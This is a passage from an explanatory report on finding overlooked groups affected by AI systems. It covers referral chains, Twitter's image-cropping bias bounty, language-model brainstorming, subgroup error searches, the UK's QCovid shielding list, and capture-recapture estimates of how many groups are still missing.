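Lim and colleagues tested their procedure at University College London, where one identity card had replaced several separate systems for getting into places like the library and the fitness centre. The system had 30,000 users and had been running for two years. The researchers surveyed and interviewed 68 stakeholders. For comparison, Lim reconstructed a list of everyone who had turned out to be a stakeholder, using the project's documents and interviews with people involved in it.

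According to The Shape of Code's *Prioritizing project stakeholders using social network metrics* (2013), a reanalysis of Lim's data, the reconstructed list had 85 people. The referral chain began with 22 names and 28 roles. After four rounds and 61 responses, it had grown to 127 names and 70 roles.

Lim and colleagues report high recall, which is the share of the reconstructed list that the chain also found. If a chain found 60 of 85 people, its recall would be 71 per cent. Extra names don't affect recall. The chain produced 127 names and the reconstructed list had 85, so at least 42 of the chain's names weren't on that list. Some may have been colleagues whom people mentioned out of politeness, while others may have been real stakeholders missing from the project's documents too. These extra names matter most for finding omissions, and the only way to sort them is to check each one.

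The chain also missed some roles on the reconstructed list, and its ranking was only moderately accurate in the reanalysis. The Shape of Code compared the network's ranking of the roles with their order on the reconstructed list, leaving out roles that appeared on only one of them. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the unweighted scores ran from 0.46 to 0.63, each with a margin of about 0.2 either way. Betweenness scored highest and PageRank was close behind, but with margins that wide the order means little.

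The procedure identified a critical role that the project had overlooked, and Lim and colleagues say that leaving it out significantly affected the project's success. It looks a lot like the procedure caught an omission, because there were documents from before the study, people in the referral chain named the role, and its absence had visibly harmed the project.

There are two reasons for caution. Two years after the launch, people at the university knew what had gone wrong with the cards, and The Shape of Code warns that hindsight probably influenced their answers. They might not have mentioned the role if someone had asked them at the start. Also, the study was about who matters to a project's success, not who is at risk from it. A project can succeed while harming people who have no influence over it, and then nobody would describe leaving them out as a mistake.

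### Why referrals stay in the same circle

A referral chain can reach someone only if a series of recommendations leads to them. Suppose officials and their contractors mostly recommend each other, and only one in 50 of their recommendations is a tenant. If ten officials each name five people, the city gets 50 names, and on average one of them is a tenant. If that tenant is too busy to reply, the next round will consist entirely of officials and contractors.

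After a few rounds, people mostly repeat names that the city already has. The list may still be incomplete, because the referrals may have reached only one circle of acquaintances. A later section explains how to estimate what referrals have missed.

Some groups have no social circle for referrals to follow. The residents who gave up halfway through the assistant's form would come up in a conversation about stakeholders only if someone had already thought of the problem. Monash University's research project *Human-centric Requirements Engineering, Stakeholder Identification*, which studies people affected by software they don't use, points out that they often don't know it affects them. A man arrested because of a facial recognition error may never find out that software was involved, so he has no reason to come forward.

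Referrals also depend on goodwill, so they are likely to miss adversaries that a threat model should include. People at the university were unlikely to recommend a criminal for an interview about its access card system, although The Shape of Code observes that criminals have a stake in how easy such a system is to get round.

Starting several chains in places with little contact between them, such as city hall, a mosque and a food bank, can make the result depend less on a lucky connection. It can also help to ask for roles as well as names, which is already part of StakeNet. A caseworker who can't name anyone who abandoned the form can still suggest "people who abandoned the form". Chains also work better where neighbours know each other, as with the pink pepper gatherers in Brazil.

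### Twitter's image cropper

Mahamadou and colleagues quote a software engineer from an earlier study who thought companies learn about unfairness only after release, "if someone raises hell online". This happened to Twitter (now X) in September 2020. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021) describes how Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted that Twitter's image-cropping software favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Over the following weekend, users tested the software on pictures of people of different races, genders and ages.

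The software scored every part of a picture for saliency, a prediction of how much people would look at it. It then tried to centre the preview on the point with the highest score. If two faces scored 0.81 and 0.80, the preview would centre on the first every time, so a tiny average difference between groups could have a large effect on who appeared.

In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Twitter's own researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) tested the cropping software on photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database. They joined two random photographs side by side, one from each of two groups, and recorded which person had the point that the software scored highest. Over 10,000 repetitions for each pair of groups, the software favoured women over men and, by a smaller margin, white people over Black people. When a white woman was paired with a Black man, the highest-scoring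 point was on the woman 63.5 per cent of the time.

Yee and colleagues dropped any combination of race and gender with fewer than 100 photographs, which left Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Asian people appear only in a footnote, which reports that the software favoured them over both Black and white people. The researchers had too few photographs to include this in the main results, and they restricted gender to male and female for a similar reason. They also investigated complaints that the software cropped pictures to women's bodies. They found that at most 3 in 100 crops missed the head for either sex, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt.

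They concluded that such tests couldn't capture all the harm a bad crop can do, and recommended removing the software. In October 2020, Twitter had promised to rely on it less, and in May 2021 the company launched a replacement for all users.

### What the bounty added

A bias bounty is an open contest that pays outsiders for showing that a system treats some group worse. The idea comes from computer security, where companies have long paid people who report flaws. Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) invited anyone to look for harms in its image-cropping software "beyond what we identified ourselves". The company shared the model and its code, and four judges helped review the entries. The contest accepted entries from 30 July to 6 August 2021, and the prizes totalled $7,000, as Tech Brew (2021) reported.

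The $3,500 first prize went to an entry showing that Twitter's cropping software favoured slimmer people and lighter skin, according to DesignTAXI's *Twitter Pays User $3,500 For Showing Its AI Favors Slimmer People* (2021), which reproduces Twitter's announcements. Another winning entry found that the software cropped older and disabled people out of photographs. The third-prize entry tested memes in two languages and found that the software favoured Latin script over Arabic, so someone who reads only Arabic might see a preview showing only the text they can't read. 9to5Mac reports a further award for showing that the software favoured emoji with light skin, and says Twitter linked to the code for each winning entry.

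| Group | Twitter's study | Bounty entries |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white women and men | Tested | Found a bias towards lighter skin again |
| Asian people | Tested, but only in a footnote | Not among the winning findings |
| Older people | Not tested | Cropped out |
| Disabled people | Not tested | Cropped out |
| Readers of Arabic script | Not tested | Latin script favoured |
| Heavier people | Not tested | Slimmer people favoured |

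Twitter's contest is the clearest case so far of a method catching omissions. A study from before the contest shows which groups Twitter had tested. Entrants then named others and supported their claims with tests of the actual model. The Next Web named the new groups in its headline, *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021).

The evidence that the bounty found overlooked groups is weakest for older people. Users had already tried the software on people of different ages during the September 2020 uproar, ten months before the contest, so the idea of testing for age did not come from the bounty alone. Disabled people and readers of Arabic are better examples, but even for them we know only what Twitter published. Its researchers may have considered disability and decided they lacked the photographs to test it.

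The strength of the evidence also varies by entry. Entrants had about a week and chose their own pictures, which can make a small effect look bigger than it is. The code was public, so another team could repeat the tests with different pictures.

Some findings are hard to interpret even if the measurements are right. The *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report* describes testing the same software for class bias with photographs of homes and belongings labelled by household income. The software favoured cheap rooms but expensive objects. The report suggests that this could lead to stereotyping or to some people being shown too rarely, but the two results point in opposite directions, so it is hard to say which group is worse off.

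It is also hard to show that the bounty changed anything for users. Hi-Network's *Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age, language and skin tone issues* (2021) reports a spokesperson's statement that Twitter had mostly eliminated the cropping software from its service, and that work began before the contest. Credit for the removal belongs to the people who complained in 2020 and to Yee and colleagues. Twitter's *Sharing Learnings From the First Algorithmic Bias Bounty Challenge* (2021), published that September, draws the general lesson that "we can't solve these challenges alone" and calls bounties a promising tool. The bounty's findings might be more useful to other companies, since Yee and colleagues list Facebook, Instagram and Adobe among those that cropped pictures automatically.

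### Later bounties

Bias Buccaneers was one of several organisations that tried to build on Twitter's example. According to its entry with the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, it set up a bounty involving Microsoft, Twitter, Splunk and Oracle, and had provisional commitments for at least two more bounties in 2023. It also planned to work with AVID, an open database of weaknesses in AI models, so that findings would remain available after a contest ended. That would address a weakness of one-off contests, because a developer who starts work two years later is unlikely to search old social media announcements.

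Humane Intelligence, which helped run the red-teaming exercises described earlier, announced ten bounties over a year with support from Google's charitable arm. The first, inspired by the DEF CON red-teaming contest, offered $10,000 in prizes, more than Twitter had, but the task was different. Entrants had to build a model that estimates whether a given prompt will lead a language model into factual errors, bias or misdirection. A winning entry could be very good at predicting known kinds of failure without identifying any new groups.

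Entrants will work on whatever wins prizes. Twitter learned of new affected groups partly because it asked entrants for harms it hadn't found. If the city wanted a bounty to extend its list of affected groups, it could publish the list and pay only for confirmed additions, not for errors.

Running a bias bounty takes more than prize money. Tech Monitor's *Could bias bounty competitions tackle AI discrimination* warns that organisers need a way to handle duplicate reports and findings they disagree with, and should be open about what they can change afterwards and how long it will take. Otherwise they may face many angry entrants who have proved that a product is biased and can see that nobody is fixing it.

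### Cost, timing and reach

| | Interviews | Referral chain | Bias bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in the case described | 28 people and 12 to 22 hours of conversation, for three tools | 61 responses over four rounds | $7,000 in prizes and about a week for entries |
| When it can start | Before anyone buys or launches the system | Once a few stakeholders are known | Once outsiders can test a working model |
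| Groups it suits | Those whom staff or users have met, or whose risk takes expertise to see | Those with some link to a person already on the list | Those whose worse treatment an outsider can measure |
| Groups it tends to miss | Those outside the interviewees' experience | Those with no link to the starting circle | Those harmed by how an organisation uses the system |

These figures aren't fully comparable. The Stanford hours exclude recruiting and analysis, and Twitter's $7,000 excludes the staff who prepared the code and reviewed the entries. Still, starting with interviews probably takes the least time and money, and a referral chain adds little more than one question to each interview. Interviews can also happen early enough to affect whether an organisation buys a system. A bounty can't begin until outsiders can use the model, and a company nervous about publicity may put it off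 until users have already complained, as they had in Twitter's case.

A big advantage of a bounty is that the people at risk don't have to take part or know anyone who does. An entrant could feed the housing assistant forms in 30 languages and discover that it fails in a language nobody at city hall knew any resident spoke. But an entrant testing a copy of the assistant on a laptop would be unlikely to think of residents without internet access. The clerk who used to serve those residents at the benefits counter could identify them as a group in a ten-minute interview.

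## Using language models and statistics to find unlisted groups

Software can search for overlooked groups much faster than a bounty entrant can, using either a language model or a statistical algorithm. A language model can read a description of a system and suggest who might be affected, even before anyone has built the system. It needs no data about the system, but its answers are only suggestions. A statistical algorithm can search a system's past results for clusters of similar cases in which the system often fails. It works from real errors, but it can find only people who are in the records.

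### Asking a model for a list

*Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to list the top three users of a system, three groups the system affects directly and three it affects indirectly. For an AI that decides whether patients need surgery, the list consisted of surgeons, primary care doctors, radiologists, three broad types of patient, family members, nurses and administrators. These entries are sensible but obvious. The list omits patients who need an interpreter and patients on blood thinners, a group that a Stanford clinician named for a different tool. The limit of nine entries partly explains the omissions, and newer models might do better.

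A model's answer can also depend heavily on what the person asking puts in the prompt. A worked prompt in *ECHO* (2025) begins with an example list of stakeholders in a bank's AI system, which includes the applicant's family and friends. It then asks who has a stake in an AI that screens job candidates. The reply includes the families or dependents of job applicants, but this shows little insight because the example had already supplied the idea.

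### Simulated stakeholders

In September 2026, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, described a system that runs a referral chain among imaginary people:

1. It starts with five roles: developers, designers, decision-makers, end users and regulators.
2. A language model plays each role in turn and lists who else the AI significantly affects, or who has influence over it. It then plays the new roles and asks again.
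3. The system merges roles with similar meanings. It stops when a round adds nobody new or after a set number of rounds.
4. It links the roles according to who recommended whom. Each simulated stakeholder reads the risks its neighbours have raised and adds its own.
5. It ranks the risks by the network position of whoever raised them, for example by betweenness, which favours stakeholders who connect separate circles.

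The merging step can drop small groups from the list. It should combine "landlords" and "property owners", but a loose setting could also combine "tenants" with "tenants without internet access" and lose the more vulnerable group.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on a companion chatbot and compared the results with 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had come up with in workshops. Five outside experts rated the risks, and the researchers converted the ratings to a five-point scale. The network versions below all use the same links and rank risks by betweenness.

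| Method | Overall quality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| One model, asked once | 3.29 | 2.32 |
| Several simulated stakeholders, no network | 3.72 | 2.98 |
| Network, five roles | 3.19 | 2.36 |
| Network, 30 specific roles | 3.73 | 3.12 |
| Network, five roles plus snowballing | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| Network, 30 specific roles plus snowballing | 3.94 | 3.42 |

Most of the gain seems to come from snowballing, which lets the list grow. Without it, the five-role network scored 2.36 for novelty, hardly better than asking one model one question. When the researchers kept the snowballing but placed the links at random, the score fell only from 3.48 to 3.22.

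The ratings are seriously flawed as evidence that the software finds new risks. The researchers used only the software's suggestions that matched something the practitioners had said, so they left out any risk that only the software had raised. They found matches for 108 of the practitioners' 244 risks, which means the software had missed more than half of them. "Novelty" here means that a risk struck the raters as unusual. One risk with the top score, from a simulated parent, was unhealthy over-reliance on the chatbot. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had documented this harm, and OpenAI had named emotional reliance as a possible risk in 2024.

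A second test measured whether the software's list helps people brainstorm. Eleven teams of young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, each received a list of 20 risks and brainstormed further consequences. The six teams with the software's list averaged 21.1 risks, against 15.6 for the five teams with the practitioners' list. Both sets of teams averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the difference was entirely in indirect ones. This is promising, but with so few teams, one talkative group could shift the average noticeably.

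Finding more risks doesn't necessarily mean finding more groups. The practitioners' list of 20 risks included the exclusion of users with conditions such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, who overlap with the people OpenAI's tests had left out in 2024. The software's list included unfair advice to "some groups". Both lists were random samples of the top-ranked risks, so one entry proves little, but a tester needs a specific group, such as people with bipolar disorder, to write test conversations. Zhou and colleagues evaluated only the risks and didn't check the list of stakeholders against an independent one, so their results don't show how many affected groups it missed.

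### What specialists added

The same weakness appears in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia et al., 2026), in which simulated participants worked out the consequences of four products. Seven specialists then reviewed the risks for three of them (an AI toy, a chatbot that imitates a dead person, and a hypothetical app for assisted dying) and added 19 risks to fill the gaps.

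Several of the specialists' additions concerned particular groups of people. A child might tell the toy about abuse, and the school and the police might never hear of it. Girls whom the toy had made enthusiastic about science might face pushback in some cultures. The app might steer women with little access to healthcare or social support towards assisted dying. The software had already warned that "vulnerable populations" could face coercion from the app, but an assessor can tell from the specialists' version whom to consult and what to check.

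The specialists still found the software's lists useful and described them as broad. One said they had never thought about a few of the risks in that way. Fröhling and colleagues also ran the exercise with 42 experts and 42 laypeople, and those who worked without AI help generally produced shorter lists than the software. That isn't surprising, since the software did the exercise 30 times for each product.

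None of the 19 additions is a confirmed omission, because nobody has verified the harms and the assisted-dying app exists only as a concept. The specialists had also read the software's list first, so their additions show what the list lacked but not what they would have thought of on their own.

### Does a model only repeat familiar groups?

A language model learns from text, so we should expect it to name the groups people have written about most. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which models asked about AI risks tended to list generic concerns such as privacy and bias. The vague entries in both studies are consistent with this worry but don't confirm it, because a model might produce a more specific list if asked for one.

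A fair test is hard to design. A current model would probably list disabled people and readers of Arabic among those image-cropping software might fail, but it may be repeating Twitter's bounty results, which have been online since 2021. Researchers could avoid this problem by using a model whose training text ended before an omission became public, or by sealing a model's list for a new system until other methods had confirmed which groups were at risk, but none of these studies did either.

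The worry matters less when the assessors have overlooked a well-known group. A model would very likely suggest disabled people and patients with limited English, for instance, both missing from the papers that Mahamadou and colleagues reviewed. It is much less likely to suggest the residents of one city who relied on a particular clerk at the benefits counter, because hardly anyone has written about them. A quick list from a model is therefore a good way to catch obvious gaps before the interviews start, but the interviews are still needed.

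A model can also play an affected person and try the system, which is called persona-based testing. The firm could have a model pose as a Somali-speaking grandmother whose grandson types for her, and hold 200 conversations with the housing assistant overnight. Any failure gives the firm a lead to check with real forms, but the firm learns less from a pass, because the model may write what its training text suggests such a family would write, without the grandson's actual spelling and shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues warn of "algorithmic caricatures" of marginalised communities, and say that nobody should submit their tool's output to auditors or regulators in place of evidence from real stakeholders. *Who Sees the Risk?* uses personas to compare how different stakeholders interpret the same risk, but a model writes both sides of any disagreement between them.

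### Searching the results for clusters

Statistical subgroup discovery can find groups that nobody has suggested. Suppose the firm has fixed the Somali forms, so the housing assistant now gets 4 per cent of forms wrong in every language, or 40 out of 1,000. The algorithm describes each form in numbers, such as the applicant's age, the time taken and the number of corrections. It then groups similar forms into clusters and counts the errors in each.

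| Cluster | Forms | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 15 | 2.5% |
| B | 340 | 13 | 3.8% |
| C | 60 | 12 | 20% |

Cluster C has five times the average error rate, but the algorithm's output doesn't show why. Someone has to read its 60 forms, and might notice that the applicants are over 70 while the answers are full of teenagers' abbreviations. Without interviewing anyone, the firm would then have found the grandparents whose grandchildren type for them. If the firm had recorded only language and income, the algorithm would probably have scattered those forms across all three clusters.

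The firm should then test new forms of the same kind, because picking the worst cluster partly selects for bad luck. Chance alone can even give a cluster a high error rate. Suppose the algorithm divides the 1,000 forms into 50 clusters of 20, and every form has the same 4 per cent chance of an error. On average, about two clusters will still contain three or more errors, a rate of at least 15 per cent.

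Testers can check such an algorithm by hiding a group they already know about. The firm could take its original test, in which 20 of the 50 Somali forms failed, delete the language column and run the search. If the worst cluster contained 60 forms and 40 of them were Somali, the algorithm would have recovered 80 per cent of the group, along with 20 other forms. That would be encouraging, but a 40 per cent error rate is unusually easy to spot. The same algorithm might well miss a group of ten forms with a 12 per cent error rate, because that group would contain only about one error.

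### Breast screening beyond race and age

The breast-screening evaluation mentioned earlier, *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues, 2025), tested an AI made by the company Lunit on 163,449 past screening exams from four US hospitals. The researchers reported results for known subgroups that they chose themselves, as in an equity audit, rather than using an automated search for clusters. The AI flagged 73 per cent of the 1,368 cancers that the original screening had found.

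| Subgroup | Cancers | Share the AI flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 653 | 71% |
| White women | 619 | 77% |
| Asian women | 61 | 69% |
| Women under 50 | 182 | 71% |
| Women aged 75 or over | 188 | 81% |
| Invasive cancers | 914 | 83% |
| Non-invasive cancers | 454 | 55% |
| Cancers with calcifications (calcium deposits) | 627 | 66% |
| Extremely dense breasts | 51 | 62% |

Brown-Mulry and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in performance by race, ethnicity or age, judging mainly by how well the AI's scores separated exams with cancer from exams without it. Other measures varied more between groups, with false alarms for 12 per cent of cancer-free exams in women aged 75 or over and 5 per cent in women under 50. For Asian women, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 57 and 81 per cent, so the study might have missed a real gap. Lunit helped to fund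 the study and three of its employees took part, but the published results include the product's weaknesses.

The largest gap was between types of cancer. Non-invasive cancers made up a third of the total and 56 per cent of those the AI missed. Brown-Mulry and colleagues suspect the AI missed more of them because they often appear as tiny calcifications, which may also be harder to see on this type of scan. An automated search might have pointed to the calcifications without anyone suggesting them, since they are visible in the images.

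But a hospital couldn't have consulted women with non-invasive cancers as a group, because none of them knows she belongs to it before a biopsy. The hospital can still protect them by warning radiologists not to rely on the AI when they see calcifications. If the hospital wants to know how these women would weigh a missed cancer against a false alarm, it has to ask screening patients in general.

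Searching for more specific groups soon leaves few cases in each. When the researchers combined race, ethnicity, breast density, cancer type and the main findings on the scan, the 1,368 cancers fell into 215 combinations, an average of about six each.

### QCovid and the shielding list

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the UK drew up a list of people at especially high risk and advised them to shield, which meant staying at home and avoiding contact with others. It later used medical records to revise the list. *Living risk prediction algorithm (QCOVID) for risk of hospital admission and mortality* (Clift, Coupland and colleagues, 2020) describes a model called QCovid, built from the records of 6 million adults in England and tested on another 2 million. The model estimates a person's risk from factors such as age, ethnicity, weight, deprivation and illnesses. The researchers chose the candidate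 factors in advance, so QCovid didn't search for unlabelled clusters.

According to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a panel of clinicians decided on 16 July 2020 that there was too little evidence to put everyone with Down's syndrome on the list, and left doctors to add them case by case. The panel later saw data from the QCovid research, in which 21 of about 4,000 people with Down's syndrome had died of Covid-19. This was a tenfold increase in risk that care homes and epilepsy didn't explain. The panel then recommended adding every adult with Down's syndrome, the chief medical officers agreed, and the UK government announced the change. The cohort study *Avoidable Mortality in Adults With Down Syndrome or With Other Intellectual Disabilities* supports the decision. It found that Covid-19 was the leading preventable cause of death among adults with Down's syndrome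 in England.

This omission is unusually well documented. A dated record shows that the list left out most of the group, the data confirmed a distinct risk, and officials acted on it. But the panel did not need software to think of people with Down's syndrome. It had discussed them in July, when an early estimate from the same Oxford team put their risk of death at nearly 15 times other people's. The records made the panel certain enough to act on a risk it already suspected.

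The second use of QCovid came closer to discovering an unlisted group. In February 2021, more than a year after the UK's first confirmed case, health officials in England used it to find people whose risk factors were dangerous in combination. *New shielding criteria* (ITV News, 2021) reported that 1.7 million more people were told to shield and that 820,000 were given higher priority for a vaccine. A fairly old, overweight man with diabetes might have qualified without having any condition on the original list. These people had no charity or patient group, and many would have learned that they belonged to a group only when they received a letter.

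Some of them may not have been at high risk. NHS Digital's *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment* explains that when a record didn't give someone's ethnicity, the software assumed the ethnicity with the highest risk. Among the 6 million adults in the original study, 19 per cent had no recorded ethnicity, so the software probably made this assumption often. It also flagged some women who had had diabetes only during pregnancy, partly because their records wrongly showed ordinary diabetes. These women could ask their doctor to take them off the list.

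Assuming the worst was a sensible way to protect people with incomplete records, but it did nothing for people with no records. The homeless patients whom equity audits miss would have received neither a risk score nor a letter.

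## Estimating how many groups are still missing

Every method so far adds names to a list, and eventually no new names appear. The list may then be complete, or people may have run out of ideas. Capture–recapture can help distinguish the two by using the overlap between independent lists to estimate how many groups are missing from all of them. Ecologists use it to count animals. For example, they mark the fish they catch one day, return them to the lake, and check what share of a later catch is marked.

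### Two lists

Suppose two teams separately list the groups that the city's housing assistant might harm. Team A names 20 groups (n1), team B names 15 (n2), and 10 groups are on both lists (m). Let N be the unknown true number of groups.

1. Team A named 10 of team B's 15 groups. That share, m/n2, is two-thirds.
2. If B's list is a fair sample of all the groups, A should have named about two-thirds of the full number too. So n1/N = m/n2.
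3. Rearranging gives N = n1 × n2 / m, which is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30.

The two lists contain 25 different groups, so about 5 are missing from both. Multiplying the number of groups that only A named by the number that only B named, then dividing by the number that both named, gives the same estimate directly (10 × 5 / 10 = 5).

With short lists this formula tends to overestimate slightly, and it gives no answer if the lists don't overlap. Chapman's correction adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 at the end: (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, or 21 × 16 / 11 − 1, which is 29.5. The correction makes little difference here. The standard 95 per cent margin of error for Chapman's estimate is nearly 7 either way, so the number of missing groups could be anything from none to 11.

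### Many short lists

Interviews and referral chains produce many short lists instead of two long ones. For these, the statistician Anne Chao's lower bound is more convenient. It is the number of groups observed plus f1²/(2 × f2), where f1 is the number of groups that exactly one person named and f2 the number that exactly two people named. If the city's interviewees name 25 groups, 8 of them named by exactly one person and 4 by exactly two, the bound is 25 + 64/8, or 33, so at least 8 groups are probably missing.

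If many groups came up only once, others probably didn't come up at all. The number of groups named twice indicates how hard the rare ones are to find. If 8 groups had been named twice instead of 4, the bound would fall to 29.

*STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, notes that the formula gives an accurate total only when the rarest species, including the undetected ones, are about equally hard to find. Otherwise it gives a minimum. If no group came up exactly twice, the formula would divide by zero, and *STADS* gives f1(f1 − 1)/2 to use instead. The city's estimate would then be 28 missing groups instead of 8, so the city shouldn't rely heavily on a result that depends on a few names.

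### Which way the errors go

| Assumption | How it can fail | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The teams' lists are independent | The teams have the same background or share ideas | Too low |
| | Each team covers a different part of the problem | Too high |
| All groups are equally easy to name | Both teams name the obvious groups and miss the obscure ones | Too low |
| Every group has some chance of being named | Neither team could have known about a group | Too low |
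| Someone matches the lists correctly | One group under two names counts as two | Too high |
| | Two different groups count as a match | Too low |
| Every entry is a real group at distinct risk | The teams pad their lists with guesses | Too high |
| The same groups are at risk throughout | A redesign between the lists endangers new groups and removes the risk to others | Too high |

Shared backgrounds and obscure groups are the most worrying problems, because they can make a poor list look complete. Suppose the assistant puts 40 groups at risk, 20 obvious and 20 obscure. Each team names all the obvious groups and 4 obscure ones, and only one of the obscure groups is on both lists. Each list then has 24 groups, 21 of which match, so the estimated total is 24 × 24 / 21, or about 27.4. The teams have found 27 groups between them, so they would conclude that they had finished, even though 13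 groups were still missing.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how far off an estimate can be when it relies on the overlap between two records that tend to miss the same items. The experiment replayed the work of AI agents, with between 316 and 353 actions in each run, while two activity logs lost records in the same outages. In 277 usable runs, the estimate from the two logs was on average 54 actions too low. Its 95 per cent interval was typically less than 4 actions wide and contained the true number in only 10 runs. An auditor could not have told from these results alone that they were wrong. When Theodoro added a different kind of record, the changes that the agents had left behind in the system, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the runs.

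The city can't tell from the lists how dependent they are, but it can calculate how much dependence would change the estimate. If the odds of B naming a group are twice as high when A has named it, the estimated number of missing groups is 10 instead of 5. If they are four times as high, it is 20.

### The 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau checks each census with a survey based on the same formula. The Bureau's *The Post-Enumeration Survey* (2021) describes how interviewers list homes and people from scratch in about 10,000 blocks, and how staff then match them to the census records. The census and the survey are the two lists, and the matches are the overlap.

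The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) explains how the bureau tries to satisfy the assumptions. The bureau keeps the two operations separate and draws up a new address list for the survey. It also allows for differences in how likely people are to be counted, such as between owners and renters.

Nationally, the survey estimated that the 2020 census was 782,000 people short, with a standard error of 821,000, so the shortfall could easily be chance. The results by group, published that March (Census Bureau, 2022), were much less reassuring. Negative figures are undercounts.

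| Group | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | −4.88% | −5.64% |
| Hispanic people | −1.54% | −4.99% |
| Black people | −2.06% | −3.30% |
| Children under 5 | −0.72% | −2.79% |
| Non-Hispanic White people | +0.83% | +1.64% |
| Asian people | 0.00% | +2.62% |

These are net figures, so people counted twice partly offset those who were missed. According to the National Academies, the 2020 census omitted 10.5 per cent of Hispanic people and 10.2 per cent of Black people, compared with 3.5 per cent of non-Hispanic White people.

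Young children provide a rare check on the method, because American birth records are nearly complete. An estimate based mainly on those records put the 2020 undercount of children under 5 at 5.4 per cent, almost twice the survey's figure. In 2010 the gap was wider, at 4.6 per cent against 0.72. The Census Bureau (2022) suggests that this is because some people whom the census misses are also more likely to be missed by the survey. Two similar teams make the same error when they overlook the same groups, and it makes their estimate of how many are missing too low, as it did the survey's.

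The survey excluded nursing homes, student dormitories and remote parts of Alaska, so it couldn't detect anyone the census missed there. The Census Bureau's *2020 Census Operational Assessment Report* also states that the survey's results did not affect the 2020 count. The Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census* lists Black people, Hispanic people, young children and renters among the groups that censuses persistently undercounted from 1990 to 2020.

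The census survey estimates how many people are missing from groups that already have a name, not how many groups are missing. An equity auditor needs the first kind of estimate. In the earlier example, only 100 of a city's 400 eligible homeless people were on a doctor's list. If a street count found 80 homeless people and 20 of them were on the list, the estimated total would be 100 × 80 / 20, or 400. People who avoid both doctors and street counters would make this estimate too low.

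### Defects in software

Software engineers have used capture–recapture since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004). Several inspectors separately read the same document and list its defects. The overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many defects remain, which helps the engineers decide whether to inspect the document again. This is closer to the city's problem because people have to notice a defect, just as they have to notice an overlooked group.

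Studies of software inspections suggest that two teams are too few for a reliable estimate. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared estimates with data from real inspections and found that with fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* adds that the models sometimes produce extreme errors in either direction, so engineers can't tell whether to trust a particular estimate. They waste time on another inspection if the estimate is far too high and let defects through if it is far too low.

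*A Comprehensive Evaluation* recommends the jackknife, a method that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it adds almost one unseen item for every item that only one person found. If the city interviewed ten people, the figures used above for Chao's bound would give a jackknife estimate of 25 + 8 × 9/10, or 32.2 groups. This is close to Chao's bound of 33, but the two results don't independently confirm each other, because both rely on the same 8 groups that only one interviewee named.

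### Uses in AI testing

No AI developer appears to have published a capture–recapture estimate of the stakeholder groups missing from a risk assessment. The nearest uses of the method are Theodoro's experiment, which counts agents' actions, and work Theodoro cites that estimates the completeness of security audits and the number of wrong labels in a dataset. In the work on labels, the intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a raw count.

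In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) address the related question of how likely the next test is to reveal a kind of failure that nobody has seen. The classic Good–Turing estimate of this probability divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If the city's interviewees mentioned groups 100 times, and 8 groups came up exactly once, the chance that the next mention would be a new group is about 8 per cent.

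If a developer recalculates an ordinary upper limit after every test and stops as soon as it looks low enough, they will too often stop on a lucky result. Li and colleagues devised a limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it. On records of real sessions with coding agents, it was also tighter than the Good–Turing limits they compared it with.

This would help a lab decide when to stop testing for common failures, but it offers little protection to small groups. If the lab stops once the chance of a new kind of failure is below 1 per cent, it could still have missed a failure that occurs in 0.07 per cent of sessions. OpenAI estimated that the same percentage of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

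### Groups have no natural unit

Stakeholder groups are harder to count than fish because one person might list "older Somali speakers" as a single group and another might list them as several. This is a serious problem for any estimate of how many groups are missing. The table starts from the same two lists and changes only how finely someone divides the 10 groups that team A alone named.

| Treatment of A's 10 unshared groups | A's total | B's total | Overlap | Estimated N | Estimated missing |
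|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left as they are | 20 | 15 | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Each split into two | 30 | 15 | 10 | 45 | 10 |
| Merged in pairs | 15 | 15 | 10 | 22.5 | 2.5 |

The estimated number of missing groups has ranged from 2.5 to 10 depending on the unit counted, with no new information about the city. Estimates in other fields also depend on the unit. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) concludes that existing records cover about 62 to 81 per cent of deaths but only 53 to 72 per cent of fatal incidents. Paraphrases cause the same difficulty in work on language models. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that counting paraphrases as separate items increases the number of items seen once, which raises the estimate of what is still unseen.

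To choose the unit, Li and colleagues suggest that a developer can count a failure as new if the fixes already in place would not deal with it. The matching rule for stakeholder groups would be to merge two entries if the same test and safeguard would cover both. This rule fits the definition of a distinct risk and gives the city a reason to separate grandparents whose grandchildren type for them from other Somali speakers. A translated form would help most of the others but wouldn't fix the grandchildren's abbreviations.

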